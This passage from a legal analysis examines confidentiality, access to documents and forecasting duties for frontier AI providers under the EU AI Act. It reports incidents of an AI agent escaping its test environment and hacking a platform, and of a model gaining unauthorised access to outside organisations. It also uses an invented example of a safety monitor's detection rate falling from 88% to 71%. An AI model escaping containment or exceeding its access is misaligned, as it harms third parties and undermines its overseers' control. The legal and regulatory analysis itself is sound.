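The Commission can also reject a claim that arrived on time, either because the information isn't secret or because there is an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. It tells the supplier, who has one week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision and disclose the information no earlier than one week after notifying the supplier of that decision, which gives the supplier time to go to court. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission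 must give a company the chance to go to court before it hands over disputed documents.

The procedure has no independent arbiter, although BSA had asked for one. The institution that wants to use a document as evidence also decides whether the document is secret, and a company that disagrees has about a week to prepare a court application.

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. Suppose that a provider called Tarn includes this paragraph in a Model Report:

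> We replaced most of the attention layers with a mechanism that needs less computing power. Reaching a given level of performance now takes 40% less computing power, and the reduction grew with model size. The model's written reasoning is now harder to follow. Our monitor caught 71% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 88% for the previous model.

Attention layers are the parts of a model that relate the words in a text to each other. The monitor is software that checks the model's reasoning for dangerous plans. Measure 7.5 covers the new architecture, the scaling result and the loss of legibility, so Tarn cannot leave them out. Tarn can mark the passage as secret without breaching Measure 7.7, because marking the passage does not hide any of its content.

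The AI Office then asks for transcripts of the monitoring tests. It may request them only if they are strictly necessary for its work, but a drop from 88% to 71% should meet that standard. It may also consult a member of the scientific panel, who is bound by Article 78 as well.

Eight months later, the Commission sends preliminary findings to a competitor, Osprey, whose monitor caught only half of the planted actions. The Commission cites Tarn's 88% as evidence that Osprey could have done better, so Tarn's paragraph is now in the case file on Osprey. It asks Tarn to justify its claim to secrecy, and Tarn replies that the whole paragraph is secret.

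The claim is strong for the first two sentences because few people know about the new mechanism, and a competitor that learned of it could save a lot of money. It is weaker for the monitoring figures, especially if Tarn has published similar results before. Even if the figures are secret, Osprey can hardly answer the accusation without them. The Commission would probably redact the architecture and tell Tarn that it intends to disclose the figures. Tarn could object within a week and, if the Commission insisted, ask the General Court to suspend the decision.

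Osprey's outside technical experts may read the whole paragraph, including the part about the new mechanism. They aren't allowed to tell Osprey what it says, but they will remember it, and few people have the expertise for this work. If Tarn's secret is valuable enough, its best protection is to persuade the Commission that this is an exceptional case in which even the experts should see only a redacted copy.

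### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain communications with a lawyer from an authority. Madden, in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, discusses it as a possible exception to the AI Office's requests for documents. The Implementing Regulation doesn't mention privilege, so companies would have to rely on principles that the Court of Justice developed in competition cases. The Court treats the confidentiality of legal advice as a general principle of EU law, so it probably applies here too.

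EU legal privilege is narrower than many American companies might expect. In *AM&S* (1982), the Court of Justice protected written communications that a client exchanges for its defence with an independent lawyer entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), it confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers doesn't qualify. A memo on systemic risk from a company's own legal department in San Francisco would therefore not be protected. A memo from an outside law firm whose lawyers were qualified only in California would also be unprotected, on the wording of *AM&S*.

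Privilege also does not protect the facts behind legal advice. A company could not hide a bad evaluation result by having a law firm commission the test, because Measure 7.3 requires all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. But it could withhold an outside lawyer's opinion on whether the result put the company in breach of Article 55. It is sensible to keep such opinions out of the Model Report, because Measure 7.7 has no exception for privileged passages.

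If the company and the Commission disagree about whether a document qualifies, the Implementing Regulation provides no independent person to examine it before the Commission does. In competition cases, a company can ask the Commission's hearing officer to examine the claim. Without that option, the company probably has to refuse to hand over the document and defend its refusal in court.

In *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but may not force a company to admit that it broke the law. If the same principle applies under the AI Act, the AI Office could ask what a model did during a test, but not why the company failed to meet its legal duties.

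### The first information requests

The AI Office began using its new powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, found the Office's earlier approach very cooperative.

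In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some for months. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) also reported requests to dozens of companies.

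Companies must answer the Commission's requests for information. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second and can then fine the company for failing to reply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaches of the Act as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The next round concerned two incidents from the summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Office found these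 insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so that month or that the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

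The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2(6), in the text on ETO AGORA, exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but this exemption is hard to apply to a model that a company intends to sell. Article 2(8) is more useful to them because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. If a company released a model without dealing with its known tendency to escape from tests, the Commission could argue that the company had failed in that duty. The Commission's case would be weaker if the model never reached the market.

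If the exemption applied, the Commission would have trouble showing that its requests were strictly necessary to exercise its powers. It would still have to keep the replies confidential.

### Replies sent before a case opens

The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic expose a gap in the Implementing Regulation. Article 9(1), the basic rule against disclosing business secrets, covers information that the Commission obtains "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the Regulation. So does Article 9(2), which requires the Commission to warn suppliers that others may gain access to their documents. Neither provision literally covers a Model Report, a reply to the August requests or anything the two companies had sent by early December.

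Such material is still protected, because Article 78 of the AI Act and Article 339 of the Treaty apply from the moment the AI Office receives it, whether or not a case follows. Before a case opens, however, the Regulation gives the supplier no set period in which to object to a disclosure and no right to a reasoned decision. The supplier would have to rely on *AKZO Chemie* and on the general right to be heard.

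The gap narrows once the Commission opens a case and adds earlier documents to the file, because the procedure for identifying and justifying secrets applies to all documents "in its file", whenever the Commission obtained them. For example, if the Commission opened a case against OpenAI and included Anthropic's replies as a comparison, Anthropic could claim secrecy under this procedure, but OpenAI's outside advisers could probably still read the replies in full.

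Article 9(2) also treats anyone who supplies documents voluntarily as agreeing to access under Article 8. On its wording, this does not cover documents from before a case opened, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. It also should not cover replies to formal requests, which companies are obliged to give. Whether it covers a Model Report is less clear, because the Code is voluntary but the duties behind it are mandatory. The practical effect is limited, since the consent covers only access under Article 8 and the supplier can still claim that particular passages are secret.

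A company can protect itself by marking its secrets when it first sends a document and explaining why they should stay confidential. The Code doesn't require this, but it would put the AI Office on notice. Otherwise, the company might have to work out years later, on a short deadline, why a particular paragraph was worth protecting.

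## When protected information may reach the public or other authorities

Even if a company marks a passage as secret, people outside the AI Office may read it. The Office may have to share it with a national authority and, under stricter conditions, may send it to a regulator outside the EU. Any EU citizen or resident can also ask the Commission for a copy. Information is far more likely to reach other authorities than the public. The Commission would probably refuse a journalist's request for a Model Report, although its usual reason for refusing would be weak if it had opened no case against the company.

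### National authorities

National market surveillance authorities check many high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If the software runs on another company's model, an authority may be unable to finish its investigation without information that only the model's developer has. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the text of the article as amended in July 2026. Under Article 75(3), an authority that has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply any information it considers relevant to whether the system complies with the Act, without delay and within 30 days.

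Because the Office decides what is relevant, it can send an extract instead of a whole Model Report. Suppose an authority wants to know why a recruitment tool marks down applicants with foreign names. It might need the developer's bias tests and an account of how the developer filtered the training data. It wouldn't need the developer's security arrangements or its plans for the next six months. If the Office doesn't have the answer, it can ask the developer, and signatories to the Code's Transparency Chapter have committed to answer requests under Article 75(3). The article does not require the Office to consult the developer before sending the information, or to tell the developer afterwards.

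The Omnibus should make these requests rarer, since the AI Office now supervises most systems whose developer also built the model. The Office must promptly forward what it learns about serious incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind to the authority in the member state where the provider or its representative is based. A national authority can also ask the Office to investigate one of these systems. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and its later progress reports must leave out confidential information.

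Article 78 binds an authority that receives information under Article 75(3). Its third paragraph covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Nobody may disclose it without first consulting the national authority it came from. The same sentence also refers to systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, and to disclosures that would endanger security. Poor drafting leaves unclear whether these conditions limit the whole rule or only an extra duty to consult the system's user. If they limit the whole rule, the paragraph would hardly ever matter for general-purpose models.

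Even on the wider reading, the paragraph does little to protect a model's developer. It doesn't require anyone to consult the Commission or the company, so an authority that received part of a Model Report from the AI Office could comply with it without asking either of them. It also requires only consultation, not consent. The developer is protected mainly by the general duty of confidentiality in Article 78(1).

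The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 may weaken with time. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor used German freedom-of-information law to request the financial regulator's file on a fraudulent investment firm. The EU's Court of Justice held that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. Under the financial legislation at issue, the regulator had to withhold information only if it was not public and its disclosure would probably harm the company, a third party or the system of supervision. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. If courts read Article 78 in the same way, a national authority might have to release old technical details it had received from the AI Office.

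### Warnings and criminal investigations

Article 78(4) does not affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. If an incident report showed that attackers could easily strip the safeguards from a widely used model, the AI Office could alert national authorities, even though the alert would reveal something the developer had reported in confidence. But because Article 78(4) only preserves existing powers, the Office would need a legal basis for the warning elsewhere, and proportionality should limit the warning to the detail recipients need to protect people.

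The same paragraph preserves duties to provide information under member states' criminal law. For example, if a prosecutor lawfully demanded a company's test results after a death, the company couldn't refuse because it had also sent them to the AI Office in confidence.

A prosecutor who wants the Commission's own copy faces another obstacle, because a protocol to the EU Treaties makes the Commission's archives inviolable. But the Court of Justice held in *Zwartveld* (1990) that the Commission must help a national judge who is investigating a crime unless it has imperative reasons to refuse. That case concerned inspection reports on alleged fraud in the Dutch fishing industry.

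### Regulators outside the EU

Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU where necessary and in line with the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, so a joint declaration on AI safety would not be enough.

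The word "regulatory" means the paragraph may not cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but is a research body inside a government department and does not regulate AI companies. A company can avoid the problem by agreeing to the exchange or by sending the same report to both governments. Companies often sign waivers allowing such exchanges when several countries review the same merger.

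Article 78 also can't control what happens to documents that the Commission sends to a company. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Commission decision fining X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had not published the decision, but the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. A decision against an AI company might cite a competitor's Model Report, so the competitor has good reason to press for redactions in the copy that the accused company receives.

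### What companies publish themselves

Under Commitment 10 of the Chapter, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, signatories publish summarised versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary". Measure 10.2 says this means if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report describes the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security measures in general terms. Without needing an authority's approval in advance, a company may remove details that would make those measures less effective, as well as sensitive commercial information, which is a looser category than trade secrets. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

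Cuts like these could lead readers to trust a safeguard too much. Tarn, the invented provider from earlier, could truthfully write in its summary that software checks the model's reasoning for dangerous plans and that the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It could leave out the monitor's fall from 88% to 71%, arguing that the figures would encourage attackers. A reader might then agree with Tarn's conclusion without realising that one of the safeguards behind it had weakened.

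Tarn could also cut the description of its new architecture, because a competitor might copy it. This is a serious reason, and Measure 10.2 would probably allow the cut. But the architecture may also be why the model's reasoning became harder to follow, so without the description, outsiders could read Tarn's conclusion about the risk but not check it properly.

### Asking the Commission for the full document

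Someone who finds the public version inadequate can ask the Commission for the original. Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that the Commission receives as well as those it writes, and applicants don't have to explain why they want them. Article 78 doesn't exempt Model Reports from this Regulation, so the Commission has to apply the two together.

Under Article 4(2) of the Regulation, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The public security exception in Article 4(1) has no public-interest override, so the Commission must withhold a description of how to defeat a safeguard if publishing it would undermine public security.

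Normally, the Commission has to read the document, explain what harm disclosure would cause, and release any parts that would do no harm. In 2024 the EU's General Court partly annulled the Commission's refusal to release Covid-19 vaccine contracts, because the Commission had not shown how disclosing certain clauses would harm the manufacturers. The Commission appealed, and Advocate General Rantos advised the Court of Justice on the case in June 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Rantos*).

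Technical data can be harder to obtain. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* reports that BioNTech's commercial interests prevailed over a request for technical data about its Covid-19 vaccine, though an appeal is pending. A Model Report's description of a new architecture looks more like that data than like a clause in a purchase contract.

Complete refusals are less common than partial ones. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission* (2026), applicants in 2025 received no access to 22.8% of the documents they requested, partial access to 48.7% and full access to 28.5%. These figures cover first replies on all subjects. The investigations exception accounted for 8% of the exceptions applied in first replies and 21.5% of those applied when applicants asked for a review.

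### The presumption of secrecy for investigation files

The EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosing certain kinds of file would cause harm, without examining each document. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) gives examples including State aid reviews, merger control and anti-fraud investigations. In each, the law gives outsiders no right to see the file and binds the Commission to confidentiality. Public access under Regulation 1049/2001 would undermine those restrictions. MLex's *Novis Insurance loses appeal against EU Commission over documents access* (2026) reports another example from May, involving an ongoing investigation into an alleged breach of EU law.

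An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that it doesn't apply to a particular document or that an overriding public interest favours disclosure, as the EU General Court confirmed in a State aid case (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2025). This is difficult for an applicant who hasn't seen the document. The Court of Justice also held in *LPN* (2013) that the applicant must point to specific circumstances rather than appeal to transparency in general. An applicant might have a stronger case if a model had contributed to a serious incident and the published summary left out the relevant tests.

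The rules of procedure of the European Commission (2024) list the files that the Commission presumes to be secret. The list does not name the AI Act, but it includes documents from procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act "and comparable administrative procedures". The Commission will probably treat the procedure for fining AI companies as comparable, since it closely follows the one under the Digital Markets Act. The list does not limit this item to ongoing procedures.

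But the Commission can't create a legal presumption by putting it in its own rules, which must comply with Regulation 1049/2001. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that no Court of Justice case law supports the presumption for the two digital laws. Two challenges to the rules were pending before the General Court when the European Ombudsman issued the recommendation in November 2025.

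Once the Commission has opened a case under the AI Act, it has a good argument for the presumption. Only the accused company has a right of access to the file, Article 78 requires confidentiality, and the Act doesn't oblige anyone to publish a Model Report. The courts accepted the presumption in merger and State aid cases because of much the same features.

The argument is much weaker for a Model Report that is not part of any case. A signatory sends one whenever it releases a new frontier model, whether or not anyone suspects a breach, so there may be no investigation to protect. The Commission could still withhold a great deal to protect commercial interests, but it should have to read the report first. A company could not insist on the presumption, because the Court of Justice held in *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), a case about clinical study reports, that an EU body may choose to examine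 a document individually even where a presumption is available.

### The dispute over X's risk report

The nearest precedent for a Model Report is X's first risk assessment under the DSA, which also requires certain companies to assess systemic risks and report to the Commission. A journalist asked for the assessment in September 2023, two weeks after the Commission received it. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, and the following June it confirmed the refusal, relying on a general presumption against disclosure.

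The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't overrule them, recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, but the Commission declined. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed a finding of maladministration in May 2026. By then X had published a redacted version, but the journalist had been trying to get the full report for more than two and a half years, which is longer than many AI models stay up to date.

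The Ombudsman's main argument would not help someone trying to obtain a Model Report. The DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments, with sensitive passages removed, even while the Commission is investigating them. A platform can't reasonably expect a document to stay entirely secret if it has to publish most of it. An AI company that has promised to publish only a summary, and only where necessary, has much more reason to expect secrecy.

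Other parts of the decision are more useful to applicants. The Commission had argued that scrutiny of a platform's compliance was a private interest. The Ombudsman rejected this, partly because new AI tools were developing so quickly. That reasoning would be at least as strong for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The Commission had also warned that disclosure would damage the trust its dialogue with platforms depended on. The Ombudsman replied that platforms are legally required to cooperate and face fines if they don't. This reply is weaker for AI models, because the AI Office needs reports that are frank as well as complete, and fines can't easily make companies frank.

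The Commission has kept to its position. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the refusal by the European Commission to give public access* describes how the Commission used the same presumption to withhold documents from two DSA investigations after a request about the 2024 presidential election in Romania. A company's lawsuit can also be a ground for refusal. *ByteDance's lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges* (Comte, 2026) reports that the General Court applied the exception for court proceedings to documents about ByteDance's Digital Markets Act designation, which the company had challenged in court.

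### Requests about the AI Act and the Code

In December 2025, a researcher asked the AI Office who had taken part in drafting the Code and what they had submitted. The correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests to EU institutions. The Commission missed its extended deadline of 29 January 2026, and on 10 February it asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents. The researcher replied that the law contained no such limit, and that the feedback forms on the first draft alone came to roughly 354 documents. The Commission later sent three messages with attachments.

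Other applicants have asked about policymaking and lobbying. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale requested the submissions to a Commission consultation. In *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic*, Vranken requested a meeting's records on behalf of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission released an AI Office slide deck in response to the request *AI Act presentation* (AsktheEU, 2025). It also gave a non-governmental organisation wider access to documents about the original AI Act proposal after a complaint to the European Ombudsman. None of these applicants asked for a company's risk documents, so the replies are a poor guide to how the Commission would handle a request for a Model Report.

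### The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive

Article 78(1)(a) requires authorities to protect trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 covers people who exercise freedom of expression, including the press, and people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. It also covers workers who need to inform their representatives, and anyone protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

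In the Directive, these are defences. If a developer sued a newspaper for publishing a leaked Model Report, the court would have to dismiss the trade-secret claim if the newspaper had acted within its freedom of expression. The defences fit the AI Office less well, because it is a regulator, not a newspaper or an employee. The most relevant defence is probably the protection of a legitimate interest, for example if the Office needed to warn a hospital that a model it used had a dangerous fault.

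Even then, Article 5 would lift only the duty to protect trade secrets under Article 78(1)(a). It would not oblige the Office to disclose anything. The Office would still have to protect security and ongoing investigations under the rest of Article 78(1), and its staff would still have to observe professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty.

### What *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* adds

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances inadequate. CK used the GDPR's right of access to ask how the credit-scoring company had reached that result, but it refused to explain fully because of trade secrecy.

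In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company thought an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when this would endanger a business secret.

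Margoni and King would apply this reasoning to secrecy claims under the AI Act, but it is of limited use for Model Reports. CK had a personal right to an explanation, which the authority could weigh against secrecy. Article 55 gives outsiders no such right, so they must rely on Regulation 1049/2001, under which the Court accepts presumptions of secrecy rather like the Austrian rule it rejected. The judgment's main remedy, sending the disputed information to an authority, also adds little when the AI Office already has the report.

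The ruling suggests that if a company objects to disclosure, the Commission should test the claim instead of accepting it. The European Ombudsman took the same view of Regulation 1049/2001, under which an institution must make its own assessment even after consulting the company.

*CK* applies directly when a lender uses a system built on a frontier model to refuse someone credit through an automated decision. The applicant can ask the lender how the system used their data, and the lender may need the model developer's help to answer. A Model Report would probably not help either of them much, because it covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, not individual credit decisions.

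## How forecasts and future business plans are treated

Most of what a signatory tells the AI Office concerns existing models, but the Chapter also requires statements about models the company has yet to build, and some of these statements will turn out to be wrong. Under the fourth recital, everyone understands that such statements may change, so a company can revise a plan or miss a date without breaking a commitment. The recital probably doesn't protect a company that gave a figure it knew to be false, or that said nothing after its estimate went out of date. No court has interpreted the recital, so the limits of its protection are unsettled.

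### What signatories must set out

In the text of the Code that Zacherl reproduces, three measures contain the main requirements.

| Measure | What the signatory sets out | Period | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | For each risk with defined tiers, when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached | No fixed limit | Framework |
| 1.3 | How it expects to develop and release its models, and how it expects people to use them | Next 12 months | Framework assessment |
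| 7.3 | The techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further, including other AI models; how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies; new or materially updated safeguards it intends to add | Six months (stated only for techniques and assets) | Model Report |

Under Measure 1.1, a company estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next risk tier, so a model in internal testing counts even if the company never releases it. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made with other providers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories must define at least one tier that their model hasn't reached, so they always have a next tier to forecast.

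The 12-month expectations under Measure 1.3 are part of a regular check on whether the Framework is still adequate. Signatories must send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but the Chapter doesn't require them to send the check. The AI Office may therefore never see these expectations unless it asks for them or they lead to a change in the Framework.

Forecasts also affect what a company has to do. Under Measure 4.2, if a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must act before going further with the model. When it decides which attackers to defend against, it must consider the expected capabilities of its models as well as their current ones. If it underestimates its own progress, its defences may be too weak for the models it develops.

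### What "subject to change" covers

Suppose Tarn, the invented provider, writes in a Model Report that it will add a second monitor to its next model by October. In September it decides the staff are more useful elsewhere and drops the plan. Under the clause, dropping the plan does not by itself break a commitment. Without the clause, Tarn's lawyers might have advised it to mention only plans that were certain, and the AI Office would have heard about fewer plans.

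Tarn may still have something to report. If it cited the second monitor in arguing that the risks were acceptable, that argument no longer holds as written. Measure 7.6 requires a new version of the Model Report when something has materially undermined the company's reasons for accepting a risk.

The clause is less useful for the safeguards that a Framework assigns to each risk tier. Although these safeguards also concern the future, since a company needs them only once a model reaches the tier, Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement their Frameworks. A company can change the safeguards for a tier by updating the Framework and explaining why, but once a model reaches the tier, the company can't cite the recital to justify skipping them.

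Formal commitments are treated differently from forecasts and plans. If a provider offers in talks with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding under Article 93(3) of the Act. If the provider then breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen a closed case under its Implementing Regulation.

Predictions also tend to come with statements about the present, which the clause doesn't cover. "We have no model in training that would pass the next tier" is true or false on the day the company sends it, even if the company's plans later change. In 2019, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million under the EU's merger rules for a false statement of this kind. When GE sought approval to buy the turbine-blade maker LM Wind, it stated that it had no offshore wind turbine in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. The Commission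 learned from a third party that GE was already offering customers a 12-megawatt one.

A company's beliefs are also facts about the present. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. EU courts don't have to follow this ruling, but it would be a sensible way to read the recital. If two of Tarn's three forecasting teams expected to pass a tier within months and Tarn reported only the third team's estimate, Tarn would mislead the AI Office even if its managers honestly preferred that estimate.

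### The duty to update, and fines for misleading answers

A signatory may change its forecast, but it has to report the change. Measure 1.3 requires it to keep the information in the Framework up to date and to record how and why each version differs from the last. It must reassess the Framework early if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined it or will, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. Under Measure 3.5, it must use its best efforts to gather information for its estimates while monitoring released models.

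The deadlines are loose. A company has five business days to send an updated Framework, but the period starts only when it confirms the update internally. The Chapter sets no deadline for starting an early reassessment, so a company that wanted to delay bad news could put off the reassessment without missing a deadline.

The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself grounds for a fine. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act. It may also fine one that failed to comply with a formal request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

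Those last words might cover any false statement to the AI Office, including one in a Framework, or only false answers to formal requests. The narrower reading seems better because the words are in the same clause as the failure to comply with a request. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, every request must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but a company that sends in its Framework gets no such warning. The Commission's summary of Article 101, which isn't legally binding, likewise refers to "requested information".

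On the narrower reading, a false forecast in a Framework could still lead to a fine, but the Commission would have to rely on other duties. It could argue that a company that misstated when a danger would arrive had failed to assess the risk as Article 55 requires, or to cooperate with the Commission as Article 53(3) requires. Both arguments are harder to win than one about a false answer to a direct question. The Commission can avoid this difficulty by formally requesting the company's current estimate. A company that answers through its lawyers remains fully responsible for what they write.

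After the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the Implementing Regulation similarly requires the company's written defence to be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission can reopen a case if its decision to close it was based on incorrect information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. So if a company uses an optimistic forecast to persuade the Commission to close a case, and the forecast proves wrong, the Commission might reopen the case even if the forecast was honest.

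### A forecast that proves wrong

Suppose that on 1 March Tarn sends the AI Office a Framework with a new estimate for cyberattacks. Tarn estimates a 40% chance that it will have a model above its current risk tier by 1 December. The next tier is for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. One of Tarn's internal models reaches that tier on 1 June, six months before the date in the estimate.

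The early date doesn't show that the estimate was bad. If the chance was the same in every month, a 40% chance over nine months implies about a 16% chance over the first three (1 minus the cube root of 0.6). To judge the estimate, the AI Office would need to examine the reasons Tarn gave and what Tarn's staff knew when they made it.

Perhaps Tarn's forecasters relied on two years of test results, and a new training technique then produced an unexpected jump. That is an honest error, and the recital protects Tarn from any complaint that its forecast date was wrong. Tarn still has to update the Framework, apply the safeguards for the new tier and estimate when it will pass the next one. It must also find the risk acceptable before it develops the model further, because Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release.

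Tarn would be in a weaker position if its forecasters had used year-old results while newer ones on its servers pointed to faster progress. Article 101 covers negligence, so the Commission might fine Tarn for giving a careless figure in reply to a formal request, even if nobody meant to mislead.

Tarn could also have made an honest estimate and then withheld the update. Suppose that by 1 April new results had convinced its forecasters that the chance was 85%, but managers put off reassessing the Framework until after a product launch. Saying that the estimate was subject to change would not excuse Tarn, because the estimate had changed and Tarn hadn't told the AI Office. Tarn would have broken its commitment to keep the Framework up to date.

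The Commission's ability to fine Tarn for this might depend on when it asked. If it sent a formal request in mid-April and Tarn repeated the 40% figure, the answer was misleading and the case for a fine is strong. If it asked in mid-March, the 40% figure was truthful, and Article 91 does not expressly require Tarn to correct it later. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 55 or the duty to cooperate.

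In the worst case for Tarn, its forecasters put the chance at 80% in February, and a manager changed this to 40% before the Framework went out. Tarn would then have misreported what it believed on 1 March, so the recital would be no defence. The Commission would have difficulty proving this, because the Framework looks the same whether the 40% was sincere or invented. It would need the February draft, which it could demand if it knew the draft existed, or an employee willing to report the change.

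The AI Office would learn more from a long record of forecasts than from any single one. If a company correctly gave each of ten unrelated events a 40% chance, nine or more of them would happen only about once in 600 tries. But forecasts about AI are rarely unrelated, because a single advance can push a model past several tiers at once. If a company's models repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it had forecast, that wouldn't prove dishonesty, but it would be a good reason to ask for the company's internal estimates.

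### When a plan is a trade secret, and for how long

The Trade Secrets Directive protects commercial information as well as technology, and its second recital mentions business plans. A plan must still meet the usual conditions. Tarn's intention to train its next model with an unpublished technique from July would probably qualify if Tarn had taken reasonable care to keep it secret. Its expectation that the next model will write better code would not qualify, because every competitor already assumes this. The 40% estimate is harder to classify. It would give a competitor some idea of Tarn's progress, but the reasons behind it would be much more useful to the competitor.

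Forecasts made with other providers can remain secret if everyone involved keeps them confidential. EU competition law also restricts what competitors may tell each other about their plans, so an aggregate forecast that doesn't reveal any one company's answer is safer than a shared spreadsheet.

Most plans lose their value quickly. Once Tarn has released the model, competitors can test it themselves, and a year-old release schedule is of little use to them. A training technique mentioned in the same paragraph might stay valuable much longer, so the schedule and the technique can lose protection at different times.

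The main authority on how information loses its confidentiality over time is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018), in which a defrauded investor asked to see a German regulator's file. The Court held that an authority must decide whether information is confidential when it examines the request for disclosure, regardless of how it classified the information on receipt. So if Tarn marks a plan as secret when sending it, the marking helps show why the plan was sensitive then, but doesn't settle whether it is still confidential two years later.

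The five-year rule in *Baumeister*, which the Court took from competition law, doesn't guarantee business secrets five years of protection. A company will struggle to call a plan a business secret once it is worthless to competitors, even if the plan is only two years old. The rule also covers only information that is confidential because of its commercial importance. The Court gave a regulator's methods and strategy as an example of information outside the rule. The AI Office's notes on which companies it planned to inspect therefore wouldn't lose their confidentiality through age alone, and the same should be true of a forecast of how a model might attack a hospital network.

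The judgment gives some support to the providers' argument about candour. The Court reasoned that supervision requires both companies and regulators to trust that confidential information will stay confidential, and that without this trust the information may not be shared smoothly. It based this on the purpose of the legislation and an earlier judgment, not on evidence of how companies behave.

In *Baumeister*, the court interpreted a directive on financial markets that binds national regulators, so the judgment doesn't directly govern Article 78 of the AI Act. *Handle with Care?* (2019), a commentary on the judgment, finds implications beyond the financial sector, and the point about timing should apply easily to Article 78. Regulation 1049/2001 has a similar rule for requests for Commission documents. Its exceptions to disclosure last only as long as the document's content justifies them,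 normally for no more than 30 years, though protection of commercial interests can last longer.

### Forecasts that could move share prices

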